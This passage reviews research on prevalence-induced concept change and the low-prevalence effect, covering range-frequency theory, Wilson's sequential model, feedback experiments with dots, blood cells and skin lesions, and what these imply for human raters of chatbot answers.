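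There is also a failed replication of the dots study. In March 2026, Lukas Röseler wrote on a FORRT page that proposes studies for replication that he had rerun the analysis of Study 1 on the original data and got the published result, but that a student he supervised had collected new data online and failed to replicate the study. Röseler gives no sample size or estimate, so it is hard to know how much weight this failure deserves. Devine and colleagues found a large effect with the same kind of dots, and Röseler still calls the phenomenon robust. He is looking for partners to run further replications, ideally in laboratories.

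*Prevalence Induced Concept Change In Gender Perceptions*, a project abstract from the University of Denver, reports on 300 people who rated faces or objects for masculinity and femininity. Those who saw only masculine or only feminine items rated them as less stereotypical than people who saw an equal mix. That fits the idea that a category narrows when its members are common, but the study compared separate groups and didn't follow anyone through a change in prevalence.

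*Hip fracture or not?* (2023) compared experts with novices at identifying fractures. Novices said "fracture" more readily when fractures were rare, as concept change predicts, but experts showed the opposite pattern. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.04), but if it is real, results from students may poorly predict how trained raters behave.

### Judging what counts as mental illness

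In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) applied the design of the research-proposal study to a concept that has changed over the years. They first had 1,031 people in Germany rate short statements about an unnamed person on a seven-point scale for how far each represented mental illness. They kept the 240 statements that raters agreed on most and sorted them by average rating. Being unable to tell reality from imagination counted as mentally ill, having few social contacts and tending to withdraw as ambiguous, and smacking one's lips while eating as healthy.

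The experiment recruited 150 students, none of whom studied medicine or psychology, and 138 remained after exclusions for failed attention checks and technical faults. Each student read all 240 statements and answered yes or no to whether each one described part of a mental illness. For 71 students, a third of the statements came from the "ill" group throughout. For the other 67, that share began to fall at statement 97 and dropped to about 4%, on the same schedule as the unethical proposals. Ambiguous statements formed a separate group and kept appearing until the end, so this study avoided the main problem with the body images.

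The students who saw fewer clear cases became more willing to answer yes. The best-fitting model here had a term for the difference between the groups' drift over the session, which is simpler than a three-way interaction. That difference was 0.51 in log-odds, an odds ratio of 1.66 (p = 0.02). If trial number ran from 0 to 1 over the session, as the size of the coefficients suggests, a drift of that size would move a statement from 50% "yes" to 62%. Speerforck and colleagues call their effects small.

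The result looks weaker still because about two thirds of the estimated shift is the decreasing group catching up with the stable group. In the same model, the decreasing group began the session 0.33 lower in log-odds, although both groups were then seeing the same mix, and ended it only 0.18 higher. The model exaggerates the early gap somewhat, because it fits a straight line and can't represent a change that began only at statement 97. But the paper says that the experimenters divided students between the conditions "systematically", which need not mean at random, so the groups may have differed from the outset.

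Speerforck and colleagues estimated their statistical power at 65%, so even if the true effect is as large as they found, a repeat with the same number of students would miss it about one time in three. They call for replication in larger and more varied samples, and note that clinicians or patients might respond differently.

### Concept creep

That paper's title uses the term "concept creep", which the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the broadening, over decades, of harm-related concepts such as abuse, trauma and prejudice. Speerforck and colleagues, like Devine and colleagues, also use it as an informal name for prevalence-induced concept change, so readers can easily assume that the laboratory effect explains the historical one.

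Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, distinguish vertical creep, in which a concept expands to include milder cases, from horizontal creep, in which it expands to include new kinds of case. In the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It has since crept vertically to include unrepeated or unintended acts, and horizontally to include shunning, online abuse and the behaviour of adults at work.

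The laboratory experiments measure only vertical creep, because they place every item on one scale and track the threshold along it. A rater of chatbot answers can show either vertical or horizontal creep. Failing an answer for a slightly misleading phrase, after years of failing only plain errors, is vertical creep. If the rater starts failing answers because they flatter the user, the creep is horizontal, and a scale of factual severity would not measure it.

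There is decent evidence that concept creep has occurred. Haslam and colleagues cite an analysis of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018, in which words such as "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma" became more frequent and some of the concepts grew broader. "Addiction", for instance, became less tied to substances and more to behaviour such as gaming. The causes are much less clear. Haslam suggested that people may have applied old words to milder threats as violence and adversity declined in the West, but he also pointed to a growing cultural preoccupation with vulnerability and risk, and to the rights movements of the 1960s.

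An experiment can separate such causes because the experimenter changes only the prevalence, whereas in society they all changed together. Social change also takes decades instead of a single session, and in that time a population's concepts can broaden because younger people replace older ones, even if no individual's threshold moves. People in society also influence each other, while a student pressing one of two keys alone in an experiment has nobody to persuade or imitate. Kitsik (2025), a philosopher, argues in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* that a concept of a problem has inflated when people use the word for more cases and also accept it when others do.

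Researchers disagree about whether the concept of mental illness broadens when illness becomes rarer or when it seems more common. Speerforck and colleagues speculate that the concept broadens when severe symptoms become less common or less visible. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (2025) describes a rival account, the prevalence inflation hypothesis, in which high reported rates of illness prompt awareness campaigns that encourage people to see ordinary troubles as disorders, which raises the reported rates further. Official diagnostic criteria don't clearly support either account. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual between 1980 and 2013. It found no general loosening of the criteria, although those for some conditions, including autism and attention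 deficit hyperactivity disorder, did become broader.

Body size raises a similar difficulty. Thin women have become more common in the media, which should widen the concept of "overweight", while the real population has become heavier, which should narrow it. Devine and colleagues use the first trend to explain the thin ideal and, more tentatively, the second to explain the growing acceptance of fatness. Both explanations may be right, but because the theory can account for change in either direction, testing it requires a measure of what people actually saw. Devine called the step from rapid laboratory judgments to broad social change "a big inferential leap" in an interview with Dolan (2022) for *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*.

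To test whether falling prevalence drives concept creep, researchers would need to count cases of a harm by a fixed definition, since official counts tend to rise when the concept broadens. They could then check whether the concept broadened after the harm declined, and whether it broadened most where the decline was steepest.

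## Why the boundary moves

Surprisingly, the boundary moves in the opposite direction to the one that would minimise errors. Once 94 dots in 100 come from the purple half of the range, a dot of uncertain colour is more likely than before to be purple, so anyone trying to guess correctly should say "blue" less often. Albrecht and Spektor note that models built to minimise errors assign more uncertain cases to the category that has become common, as did a small neural network they trained. The people in the 2018 experiments, who received no feedback, said "blue" more often.

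Two models explain why the boundary moves, and both assume that people judge an item by comparing it with others. In range-frequency theory, they compare it with the whole spread of items they have seen. In a model that the psychologist Robert Wilson published in 2018, they compare it mainly with the last few.

### Range and rank

Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in 1965. He argued that a rating depends on where the item lies between the extremes and on how many of the other items fall below it. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, writes this as a weighted average:

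J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the proportion of the range that lies below the item, F is the proportion of items that lie below it, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the range. Suppose a rater has seen answers with severities from 10 to 60. The current answer has a severity of 30, and seven in ten of the earlier answers were milder. Then R is 20/50, or 0.4, and F is 0.7. With equal weights, the judgment J is 0.55.

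Parducci's equation describes ratings on a scale, so we need a cutoff to get a yes-or-no verdict from it. Suppose a rater says "flawed" whenever J is above 0.5. Suppose also that severity runs from 0 to 100, w is 0.5, and the answers are spread evenly over that range. For an answer of severity 50, R and F are then both 0.5, so J is 0.5 and the boundary is at 50.

Suppose the model now improves until 94% of its answers fall below 50, with the extremes unchanged and the answers spread evenly within each half. An answer of severity 50 is still in the middle of the range but is now worse than 94% of the others, so J rises to 0.72. For answers below 50, F is 0.94 × severity/50, and J reaches 0.5 at a severity of 34.7. The boundary has dropped from 50 to about 35, although w and the cut are unchanged.

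In this example, the share of answers above 50 falls from 50% to 6%, but the share the rater flags falls only from 50% to 35%. A rater who used only the range (w = 1) would keep the boundary at 50 and flag 6%. A rater who used only the ranking (w = 0) would flag the worse half of the answers no matter how good they became.

The 2018 experiments didn't test what happens when something already rare becomes rarer, but the same arithmetic suggests that the boundary would move only slightly. If the share of answers above 50 falls again, from 6% to 1%, the boundary moves from 34.7 to 33.6. It drops further, to about 28, if the share stays at 6% but the worst answer the rater remembers has a severity of 60 instead of 100. So if the theory is right, raters of very good models become stricter mainly because the range of answers they remember no longer includes terrible ones.

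Parducci also derives a formula for the average of all the judgments:

average J = 0.5 + w × (average item − midpoint of the range) / range

It follows from the first equation because the average rank is always one half. In the example, the average severity falls from 50 to 28, and the average judgment falls from 0.50 to 0.39. With a fixed standard, the average judgment would have fallen to 0.28. If the extremes don't change, w is therefore the fraction of a real improvement that shows up in the average rating, here one half.

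The theory has predicted real ratings well. In a 1968 experiment, people turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 7. The winnings averaged 14 cents in both conditions, but in the first they ranged from 1 to 21 cents and large sums were common, while in the second they ranged from 7 to 27 cents and small sums were common. The average rating was 4.5 in the first condition and 3.4 in the second, and the formula with w = 0.5 had predicted 4.5 and 3.5.

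Parducci lists ten such comparisons, including ones involving money, the sizes of squares, sweetness and facial expressions. In all ten, people rated a mid-range item higher when low values were common, but their average rating for the whole set was lower. The same pattern appears in the invented example, where a middling fault looks worse once most answers are good, but the average judgment still improves. This is one way people could widen a concept and still notice progress.

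### Widening the range of the rare category

If falling rank lowers the boundary, adding more extreme examples of the rare category should raise it again, because a borderline item then lies lower in the range. In Parducci's equivalent example with money, replacing half of the 21-cent prizes with 30-cent ones should lower average satisfaction from 4.5 to 4.0, because every other prize now looks smaller.

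Levari tested this idea on concept change in 2022. As Albrecht and Spektor describe it, he widened the range of the rare category while making its members rarer, which reduced or eliminated the shift. For a rater of chatbot answers, the equivalent would be seeing severe errors less often, but with some much worse than before.

This result favours range-frequency theory over the idea that people compare each item with the average of what they have seen. Suppose the rare 6% of answers now spread from severity 50 to 200. The average rises only from 28 to 31, well below the original 50, so a rater who went by the average would still show nearly the whole shift. Under range-frequency theory with w = 0.5, the boundary rises from 35 to 42, which reverses about half of the shift.

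Moving the boundary back to 50 would take a worst answer of severity 833, which is hard to imagine, but with w = 0.8, a worst answer of severity 128 would be enough. If widening the range modestly does eliminate the shift, people must give the range much more weight than the ranking.

*Swiping colors in virtual reality* (Aizenman, Goll and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the range matters by itself. Participants played a game in 16-minute blocks, each with about 840 cubes. The cubes had coloured stripes and flew towards the participants, who struck each one with whichever of two coloured sabers matched it better. Between blocks, the experimenters dropped a hue from one end of the set and added one at the other, for example to make the set bluer. The border between "blue" and "green" answers moved about half as far as the set did. It still moved in a second experiment, with ten new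 people, in which the experimenters kept the two colour categories equally common.

The simplest version of the theory does not explain the half-way result. In the first experiment, the hues moved along the scale with their frequencies unchanged, so the theory predicts a full shift based on both range and ranking. Aizenman and colleagues suggest that observers may have used stable reference points, such as a green that looks neither yellowish nor bluish. Memory of earlier blocks could also have contributed, since everyone played three blocks in a session. In either case, the "items seen" in the theory have to include some from before the current block.

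### The last few items and the last few answers

Wilson's model has no range and no ranking. It predicts each answer from the current item, the items just before it and the answers the person has just given. For the dots, it can be written as:

log-odds of "blue" = β₀ + β₁x − β₂X + β₃A

Here x is the blueness of the current dot, measured from the middle of the range, so purplish dots have negative values. X is a decaying sum of the earlier dots' blueness, and A is a decaying sum of the earlier answers, counting "blue" as +1 and "not blue" as −1. In each sum, the most recent term has a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. Each sum has its own λ, and a larger λ means a longer memory. Including β₀, which measures a general leaning towards "blue", the model has six numbers to estimate.

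The minus sign in the equation above is a choice of notation that makes a larger β₂ always mean a stronger push away from the earlier items. Devine and colleagues print a plus sign before every term, but they describe people with a high weight on past items as tending to choose the opposite of what came before. With a plus sign, that tendency requires a negative weight.

This push is called contrast. It arises partly because people find it easier to tell how an item differs from the last one than to place it on an absolute scale. After a very purple dot, a slightly purple one is a large step towards blue. Lin and Little describe the same effect in *Further tests of sequence-sensitive models in a modified Garner task*, where each item had a known right answer. People were slower and less accurate on an item near the category boundary if the previous item was from the same category but far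 from the boundary, apparently because they took a big change as a sign of a new category. The previous item had almost no effect on responses to items two or three steps from the boundary. The dot curves likewise shifted in the middle but not at the ends.

Past answers have the opposite effect, since raters tend to repeat them. Successive items are often alike, which makes the last answer a sensible starting point for the next, and some people also just keep pressing the same key. Lin and Little report a related effect, in which an item near the boundary was harder to classify immediately after a very similar item from the other category.

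Both influences are present when prevalence is stable, but their effects roughly cancel out over a session because purple and blue dots appear in random order. When the two halves are equally common, the four dots before any given dot all come from the purple half only one time in 16. When only 6% of dots are blue, this happens 78% of the time. Contrast then pushes almost constantly towards "blue", while repetition pushes towards "not blue" because most recent answers were "not blue". The concept widens if contrast is stronger.

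In an invented example, people call a shade blue half the time, which means log-odds of 0. After the drop in prevalence, contrast adds 1.2 on average and repetition subtracts 0.5. The log-odds rise to 0.7, so people call the shade blue 67% of the time. A person more inclined to repeat answers, for whom repetition subtracts 0.9, would call it blue only 57% of the time.

The model can therefore forecast the shift from data in which no shift occurs. A researcher estimates the six numbers from verdicts given while prevalence was stable, by checking how answers to the same shade depend on what happened to come before. The researcher then runs the model on a sequence in which blue dots become rare to predict the change. Wilson did this with the 2018 data and could predict the size of the shift in dots, faces and research proposals.

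On this account, the term "concept change" is somewhat misleading. None of the six numbers changes during the session, so the person's underlying standard is constant, and the curve moves only because the recent past has become lopsided. Lin and Little also recount a 2016 comparison of two models, by Little and other colleagues, that supports this view. In the first model, the previous item shifts the decision boundary. In the second, people recall earlier items and answer according to which ones the present item resembles. Most participants' results did not fit the first model. A flaw threshold may therefore be a useful summary of many verdicts rather than something a rater holds in mind.

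### Older adults as a test

Wilson's model allows opposite predictions about how old age affects the shift. Older people tend to repeat responses even after circumstances change, which should shrink the shift. But they also tend to rely more on cues from their surroundings than on an internal standard, which should strengthen contrast and enlarge the shift. Devine, Wilson and colleagues designed a 2020 study comparing younger and older adults (average ages 22 and 70) to test these predictions.

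When blue dots became rare, older adults changed their judgments much less than younger adults did. The share who called a dot a third of the way along the scale blue rose from 30% to 58% among older adults and from 19% to 73% among younger adults. The three-way interaction was 17.44 for older adults and 25.74 for younger adults, a highly significant difference.

When Devine and colleagues fitted the model to the dot judgments, older adults gave past answers more weight on average than younger adults did (0.69 versus 0.65), and the influence of those answers faded more slowly (λ of 0.51 versus 0.45). They conclude that a tendency to repeat answers may partly explain why older adults resist the effect.

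The details of the fit make this explanation less convincing. The published intervals for the weight on past answers centre on +0.21 for being older, +0.35 for being in the decreasing group and −0.32 for the combination of the two. If we read these as differences from young adults in the stable group, which reproduces the gap between the published averages to within 0.01, older adults repeated their past answers more than younger adults did when prevalence was stable, but slightly less when it fell. The extra repetition therefore seems to be missing from the group in which it was supposed to limit the shift.

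The +0.35 is a problem for the model. Wilson's forecasts rely on the assumption that people respond to past items and answers in the same way whatever the prevalence, yet young adults in the decreasing group weighted past answers considerably more than those in the stable group. The repetition term may have absorbed some other change that the equation leaves out. The model also showed no notable age difference for the research proposals, even though only the younger adults had shifted significantly.

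Devine and colleagues offer response times as another explanation. Older adults took 0.21 seconds longer per dot and 2.43 seconds longer per proposal. If they were slower simply because of age, the longer gap between items may have weakened the influence of earlier ones. If they were slower because they were taking more care, then taking more care might protect younger people too. The study can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

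Confidence may also affect how much the boundary moves. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger asked 81 people to sort cartoon-like characters into two kinds and say how sure they were. In one group, the target kind fell from 50% to 10% of the characters after a quarter of the session. People who had been more confident before the drop made fewer false alarms after it. This is a correlation, and people may have been confident because they were better at the task. Still, it would fit with older adults' resistance to concept change, since Ammalainen and Eppinger cite research in which older people were overconfident in their decisions and less likely to change their beliefs.

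### Perception or labelling

A rater who starts to fail the answer about summer may now find "leans in closer" more misleading than it seemed in March. Or the phrase may seem as misleading as before, but the rater has begun to apply the word "flawed" to faults of that size. We can't tell which has happened from presses of a key marked "blue" or "not blue", because both changes move the response curve in the same way. The two equations don't distinguish them either, since each links items to answers without modeling what happens in between.

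One way to find out is to have people compare colours without asking them to name a category. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, Mühlbauer reports replicating the colour shift in two experiments. In a further task, people judged only how similar colours were, three colours at a time. Mühlbauer used these judgments to build a map in which similar colours lie close together. The map for people who saw equal numbers of blue and purple items differed from the map for people who saw 90% of items from one category.

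So at least for colour, more seems to change than the label. But the abstract doesn't give the size of the difference, and a judgment of similarity is still a decision. A person who has just seen many purples may pay closer attention to small differences between them without seeing the colours any differently.

In the last experiment by Aizenman and colleagues, all the hues were green, so there was no border between colour names to shift. People's dividing line between the two sabers still moved partway with the set of hues, so a change in the meaning of a colour word can't be the only cause. However, choosing which of two sabers is closer in colour is a different task from deciding whether a dot is blue.

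A purely visual explanation seems less plausible for the research proposals, because eyes can adapt to purple but not to the meaning of a sentence about a plant that causes itching. If one mechanism explains both tasks, it probably involves comparing items in memory. Two separate mechanisms are also possible, and might explain why the effect is so much weaker for proposals.

The distinction may matter less for comparative verdicts. In range-frequency theory, a worse item is always higher in the range and has at least as high a rank, so its judgment is also higher. The boundary can therefore move a long way without reversing the order of two answers that a rater judges together, although the move can change how far apart they seem.

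### Speed, permanence and remedies

Mühlbauer found that both range-frequency theory and criterion setting theory could predict the time course and size of the colour shift. Criterion setting theory is an older theory related to Wilson's model, and it holds that recent items and answers move a decision criterion. Because both theories can predict the shift, data from the ordinary dot task may never show which kind of model is right. The models differ more in what they imply for other situations.

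| Situation | Range-frequency theory | Wilson's model |
|---|---|---|
| Severe flaws suddenly become rare | The threshold falls as the rater's sense of the range and ranking catches up | The threshold falls within a few items |
| The old mix returns | Recovery depends on how long the rater remembers the recent items | The threshold recovers within a few items |
| A few extremely bad answers appear | They counteract the shift for as long as the rater remembers them | They matter only for the next few verdicts |

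The estimates for past answers suggest that the memory in Wilson's model is short. With a λ of 0.45, the fourth-last answer counts for only 9% as much as the last one. If past items fade at a similar rate, the shift should disappear within about ten items once flaws are common again. Each verdict should also depend on the item just before it, but Chen and colleagues did not find this momentary contrast in Chatbot Arena votes.

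Range-frequency effects could appear just as quickly, because people don't need many items to form a sense of the range. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, had people sort 30 numbers, one at a time, into five ordered bins. After only five numbers, people's use of the bins already depended on whether the numbers came from an even, bell-shaped or lopsided distribution. The screen showed the running average and count for each bin, which must have helped.

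Zhang and colleagues also found that early habits tended to persist. The number of items a person had put in a bin after five trials correlated with the number after 30, at 0.38 to 0.62 depending on the bin. But if the later totals include the first five items, as they appear to, that overlap would produce a correlation of about 0.41 even if early choices had no influence on later ones. The correlations were higher, 0.62 to 0.76, when people sorted arcs of a circle. If early choices do influence later ones, the first few answers a rater sees from a new model could affect how they judge many later answers.

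How long the shift lasts is an open question. Albrecht and Spektor point out that even models that update a person's store of remembered items don't settle whether the category changes permanently or only while the unusual mix continues. Researchers could test this by restoring the original mix after the drop and counting how many items people need to return to their old standard, or by bringing them back the next day. For professional raters, Wilson's model as fitted implies that each day's standard depends on that day's queue, whereas under range-frequency theory, last year's terrible answers could keep the threshold up for as long as the rater remembers them.

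Both models give little reason to expect that trying to be consistent will help. Albrecht and Spektor see the automatic adjustment in range-frequency theory as a strength because it explains why the shift persisted even when people were told to be consistent. But the chance of a bonus does seem to have reduced the shift in the dot study by Levari and colleagues. Neither equation includes effort, so the bonus must have changed one of the weights, perhaps by making people try harder to remember the extremes.

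Adding severe errors to a rater's queue should help under both models, but the number needed differs. In Wilson's model, there must be enough added errors to balance the answers the rater has recently seen. A queue of 100 answers, 6 of them with severe errors, would need 88 more severe ones to reach an even mix, and the rater would spend nearly half the time on planted errors. Under range-frequency theory, a few planted answers can be enough, provided they are worse than anything the rater would otherwise see.

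That version could easily go too far. With w = 0.5, stretching the scale from 100 to 200 moves the boundary back from 35 to 42, which is still too strict. With w = 0.8, it moves the boundary from about 43 to about 77, and the rater would pass answers that anyone would have failed before. Before using this remedy, a supervisor would have to measure how much weight the raters give to the range.

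## How feedback reverses the effect

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people who are looking for something tend to miss more of it when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who directs the Visual Attention Lab at Brigham and Women's Hospital, says in WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011), "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it." This low-prevalence effect works in the opposite direction from concept change.

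In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. Misses rose sharply when the share of bags containing a weapon fell from 50% to 2%. WBUR reports that people in Wolfe's laboratory missed about 4 of 20 weapons when weapons were common, and 8 or 9 of the same 20 when they were rare. According to Lyu and colleagues, this was mainly because people wanted more evidence before calling an ambiguous shape a weapon. The weapons were no harder to see. Researchers call this a conservative shift. The term is confusing when applied to raters of AI output, because a rater who is conservative about saying "flawed" is lenient and has a higher flaw threshold.

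The effect is hard to correct. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010) describes two attempts to correct it in people searching X-rayed bags for weapons. People answer "no weapon" too quickly when weapons are rare, so the experimenters warned anyone who went too fast. The warnings slowed these answers by about 0.7 seconds, but people still missed 40% of the weapons. Having two people check the same bags independently helped only slightly, because both tended to miss the same weapons.

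Rarity made people less likely to say "weapon" but more likely to say "blue". Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference. They doubted that it came from searching a cluttered bag rather than judging a single dot, because older studies had found the low-prevalence effect with single items too. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), participants in the 2007 study were told after each bag whether they were right. The students in the 2018 dot experiments got no such feedback.

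### Dots and shapes, with and without feedback

Lyu and colleagues, including Levari and Wolfe, tested this directly in a 2021 study. They recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 51, excluding those who pressed one key throughout or had few responses of a plausible speed. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every dot and 600 without feedback, in either order. In both series, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. That share then dropped abruptly and without warning to 10% for the remaining 400.

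Without feedback, the response curve moved to the left after the drop, as in 2018, so people called more of the in-between shades blue. With feedback, it moved to the right, and the same people called fewer dots blue at every shade. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed in either series, so the shifts were in the criterion. In a pilot experiment, the concept of blue narrowed about twice as much with feedback as it widened without it.

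People could also learn from the feedback that the experimenters' dividing line for "blue" was halfway along the scale. That could explain why the category didn't widen, but it doesn't easily explain why the category narrowed, because the dividing line was the same before and after the drop.

With feedback and few blue dots, people sometimes answered "not blue" even to the bluest shades, though a modest change of threshold shouldn't affect those answers. Lyu and colleagues suggest that haste may be partly responsible, because people answered 31 milliseconds faster once blue dots were rare. But people sped up by almost as much in the series without feedback, and those who did that series first made no such errors, so haste can't fully explain them.

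A second experiment replaced the dots with computer-generated shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded. Lyu and colleagues told 48 people that the rounded ones were called "Boubas", showed them examples, and asked whether each new shape was a Bouba. Boubas then fell from 50% to 10% of the shapes. With feedback, people narrowed the category again. Without feedback, they widened it if they did that series first, but not if they had just finished the series with feedback. In that case, they stayed as cautious as they had been at the end of the feedback series, even though Boubas were common again at the start of the new one.

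Sensitivity fell slightly in this experiment, for example from 2.59 to 2.33 in one of the groups with feedback. In other control experiments, Lyu and colleagues changed the colours to red and green, used textures, and had people respond in a different way. None of these changes reversed the direction of the shift as feedback did.

### What a rater can notice

Lyu and colleagues think the effect reverses because feedback lets people reliably tell how often they are wrong, and in which direction. Without feedback, people can still notice roughly how often they say "yes".

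An invented example shows how the two kinds of information conflict. A rater catches 80% of flawed answers, wrongly flags 20% of sound ones, and keeps the same threshold while the model improves. The table gives the results for 100 answers.

| | 50 answers flawed | 10 answers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Flawed answers missed | 10 | 2 |
| Sound answers flagged | 10 | 18 |
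| All answers flagged | 50 | 26 |

A rater without feedback sees only the bottom row. They used to flag 50 answers in every 100 and now flag 26. The drop could mean that the answers are better or that the rater has become too lenient. A rater who suspects leniency will compensate by flagging more borderline answers, which widens the category.

A rater who gets feedback learns about the errors in the two middle rows. Misses and false alarms used to be equally common, but now there are nine false alarms for every miss. The rater naturally responds by flagging less, which narrows the category. Lyu and colleagues think people probably make this adjustment unconsciously.

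The second response does reduce errors. If we assume the normal curves of signal detection theory, the rater in the example makes the fewest errors by raising the threshold until they flag only about 1 of the 90 sound answers. Total errors then fall from 20 to about 8, but nearly 7 of those are misses, so the rater lets through about two thirds of the flawed answers. Flagging nothing would produce only 10 errors. When flaws are rare, a rater can therefore have a low error rate and still be almost useless, unless the scoring counts a miss as worse than a false alarm.

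The feedback half of this explanation has good support. If people react to the errors they hear about, false reports of errors should also change their judgments. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer, even though cancers were rare.

The part of the explanation about raters without feedback is less well supported. If the students in 2018 widened the category "blue" because they mistook their falling number of "blue" answers for their own error, warning them that blue would become rarer should have prevented this, but the students who were warned widened it anyway. Lyu and colleagues reply that people who know a target may be rare can still adjust too little for its rarity.

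The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's model, in which people tend to repeat their recent answers. Someone who compensates for too many "not blue" answers does the opposite. Both could be true if people repeat their answers over the next few dots and compensate over the next few dozen. But contrast with recent items can explain the widening by itself, even if people don't keep count of their answers.

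### Blood cells and skin lesions

Unlike an in-between dot, a cell is either cancerous or not. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested whether feedback matters as much with medical images, and whether experts respond to it the way novices do. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia.

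The study analysed data from 25 novices, who first had to reach 80% accuracy on practice images, and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. Each person judged 360 images of cells with feedback and 360 without. Blast cells made up half of the first 120 images in each series and 20% of the rest.

With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" when blast cells became rare. The published regression implies that the criterion, c, rose by about 0.6 among novices and 0.3 among experts, and the experts' shift was significantly smaller. Among professionals, more experience made no visible difference. Those who reviewed over 1,000 blood smears a year shifted significantly, as did those who reviewed fewer than 500, though each of these two subgroups had only nine people.

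Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. But the most important comparison, among people who hadn't yet received feedback, included 13 novices and 9 experts, so the study could easily have missed a small widening. The drop to 20% was also milder than the drops to 6% or 10% in the dot experiments.

*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) had far more data. Over six days, 803 people in 78 countries used a phone app to classify photographs of skin as melanoma (a cancer) or harmless moles. They made over 300,000 judgments, in blocks of 80 images. Melanomas made up either 50% or 20% of a block, and the app gave feedback either after every image or never. Many participants were medical students, and some hoped to win cash prizes.

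Feedback again produced the low-prevalence effect. Without feedback, people were very slightly more willing to say "melanoma" when melanomas were rare, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

The next table shows the average criterion without feedback in both studies. A fall means that people became readier to report cancer.

| People judging without feedback | c at 50% prevalence | c at 20% prevalence |
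|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, novices, before any feedback | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| Blood cells, novices, after the feedback series | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Blood cells, experts, before any feedback | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Blood cells, experts, after the feedback series | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Skin lesions, all participants | 0.34 | 0.31 |

Four of the five changes are in the direction of concept change, but the largest is only 0.13. So for medical images, removing feedback eliminates the low-prevalence effect but doesn't clearly produce the opposite effect.

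One reason may be that these tasks have a clearer standard. Reviewing earlier work in their blood-cell article, Lyu and colleagues conclude that concept change is robust when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is, and have no clear standard for recognising it. Results are less consistent when the standard is somewhat clearer. In three studies, people judged without feedback whether two photographs showed the same face. One study found a shift towards reporting the rare category, one found a small shift, and one found none.

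### How long the lesson lasts

The novices in the blood-cell study who had done the series with feedback began the next series with a criterion of 0.89, although half the cells were now blasts. They were no less cautious 120 images later. Because they no longer received feedback, they had no way to discover that blast cells had become common again.

Wolfe found the same kind of carry-over with skin lesions. After a block with feedback and few melanomas, people were less willing to say "melanoma" in their next block, and after one with feedback and many melanomas, they were more willing. These effects were modest, but they were as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, and they appeared even when more than two hours separated the blocks. Wolfe found no sign that they faded, even when people came back a day or more later. He compares them to the effects of education, since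 people don't forget the capital of Sweden within hours of learning it.

Blocks without feedback had no measurable influence on the next block. This fits the prediction of Wilson's model that concept change wears off quickly, but it is weak evidence because so little concept change occurred in this study that there was little to carry over.

The experts may have learned a similar lesson at work. They were already cautious before the experimenters gave them any feedback, with a criterion of 0.37. The blood-cell article suggests that they were used to blast cells being rare, though nobody knew how common such cells were in their laboratories. A professional rater of AI output who has spent years with one mix of good and bad answers might likewise keep the habits they formed there.

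### When the target is hidden

In all of these tasks, raters can plainly see the item they have to judge, but an airport screener has to find the weapon first. The screener can miss it either by deciding that a suspicious shape is harmless or by giving up the search before seeing the weapon.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested the effect of feedback on a search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. With feedback, 106 people missed more Ts when Ts were rare and gave up sooner on displays without one. In a separate experiment without feedback, 98 people reported more Ts that weren't there when real ones were rare, but prevalence had no reliable effect on their misses or search times. Cox interprets these false alarms as concept change. But if misses really stayed the same while false alarms rose, people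 had also become worse at telling displays with a T from those without, so this was not a pure change of criterion like the one for dots.

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without feedback. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made the criterion more conservative by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Feedback after every display increased the shift by 0.97, with a wide interval from 0.08 to 1.86, which implies that the shift without feedback still averaged roughly 0.8 or more. So feedback reverses the effect of rarity when people classify items in plain view, but when they have to search, it usually makes a conservative shift larger.

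These averages may be too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable effect of summary feedback given after a whole block, but all their evidence on this came from one publication.

One reason searchers may become cautious without feedback is that they already know, or come to believe, that targets are rare. The blood-cell article cites studies in which medical experts showed the low-prevalence effect without feedback, probably because they knew how rare disease was in their work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried to make targets seem more common. Students searched without feedback for Ts that appeared in only 10% of displays. When the experimenters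 mixed in 50 extra displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays and made hardly any more false alarms.

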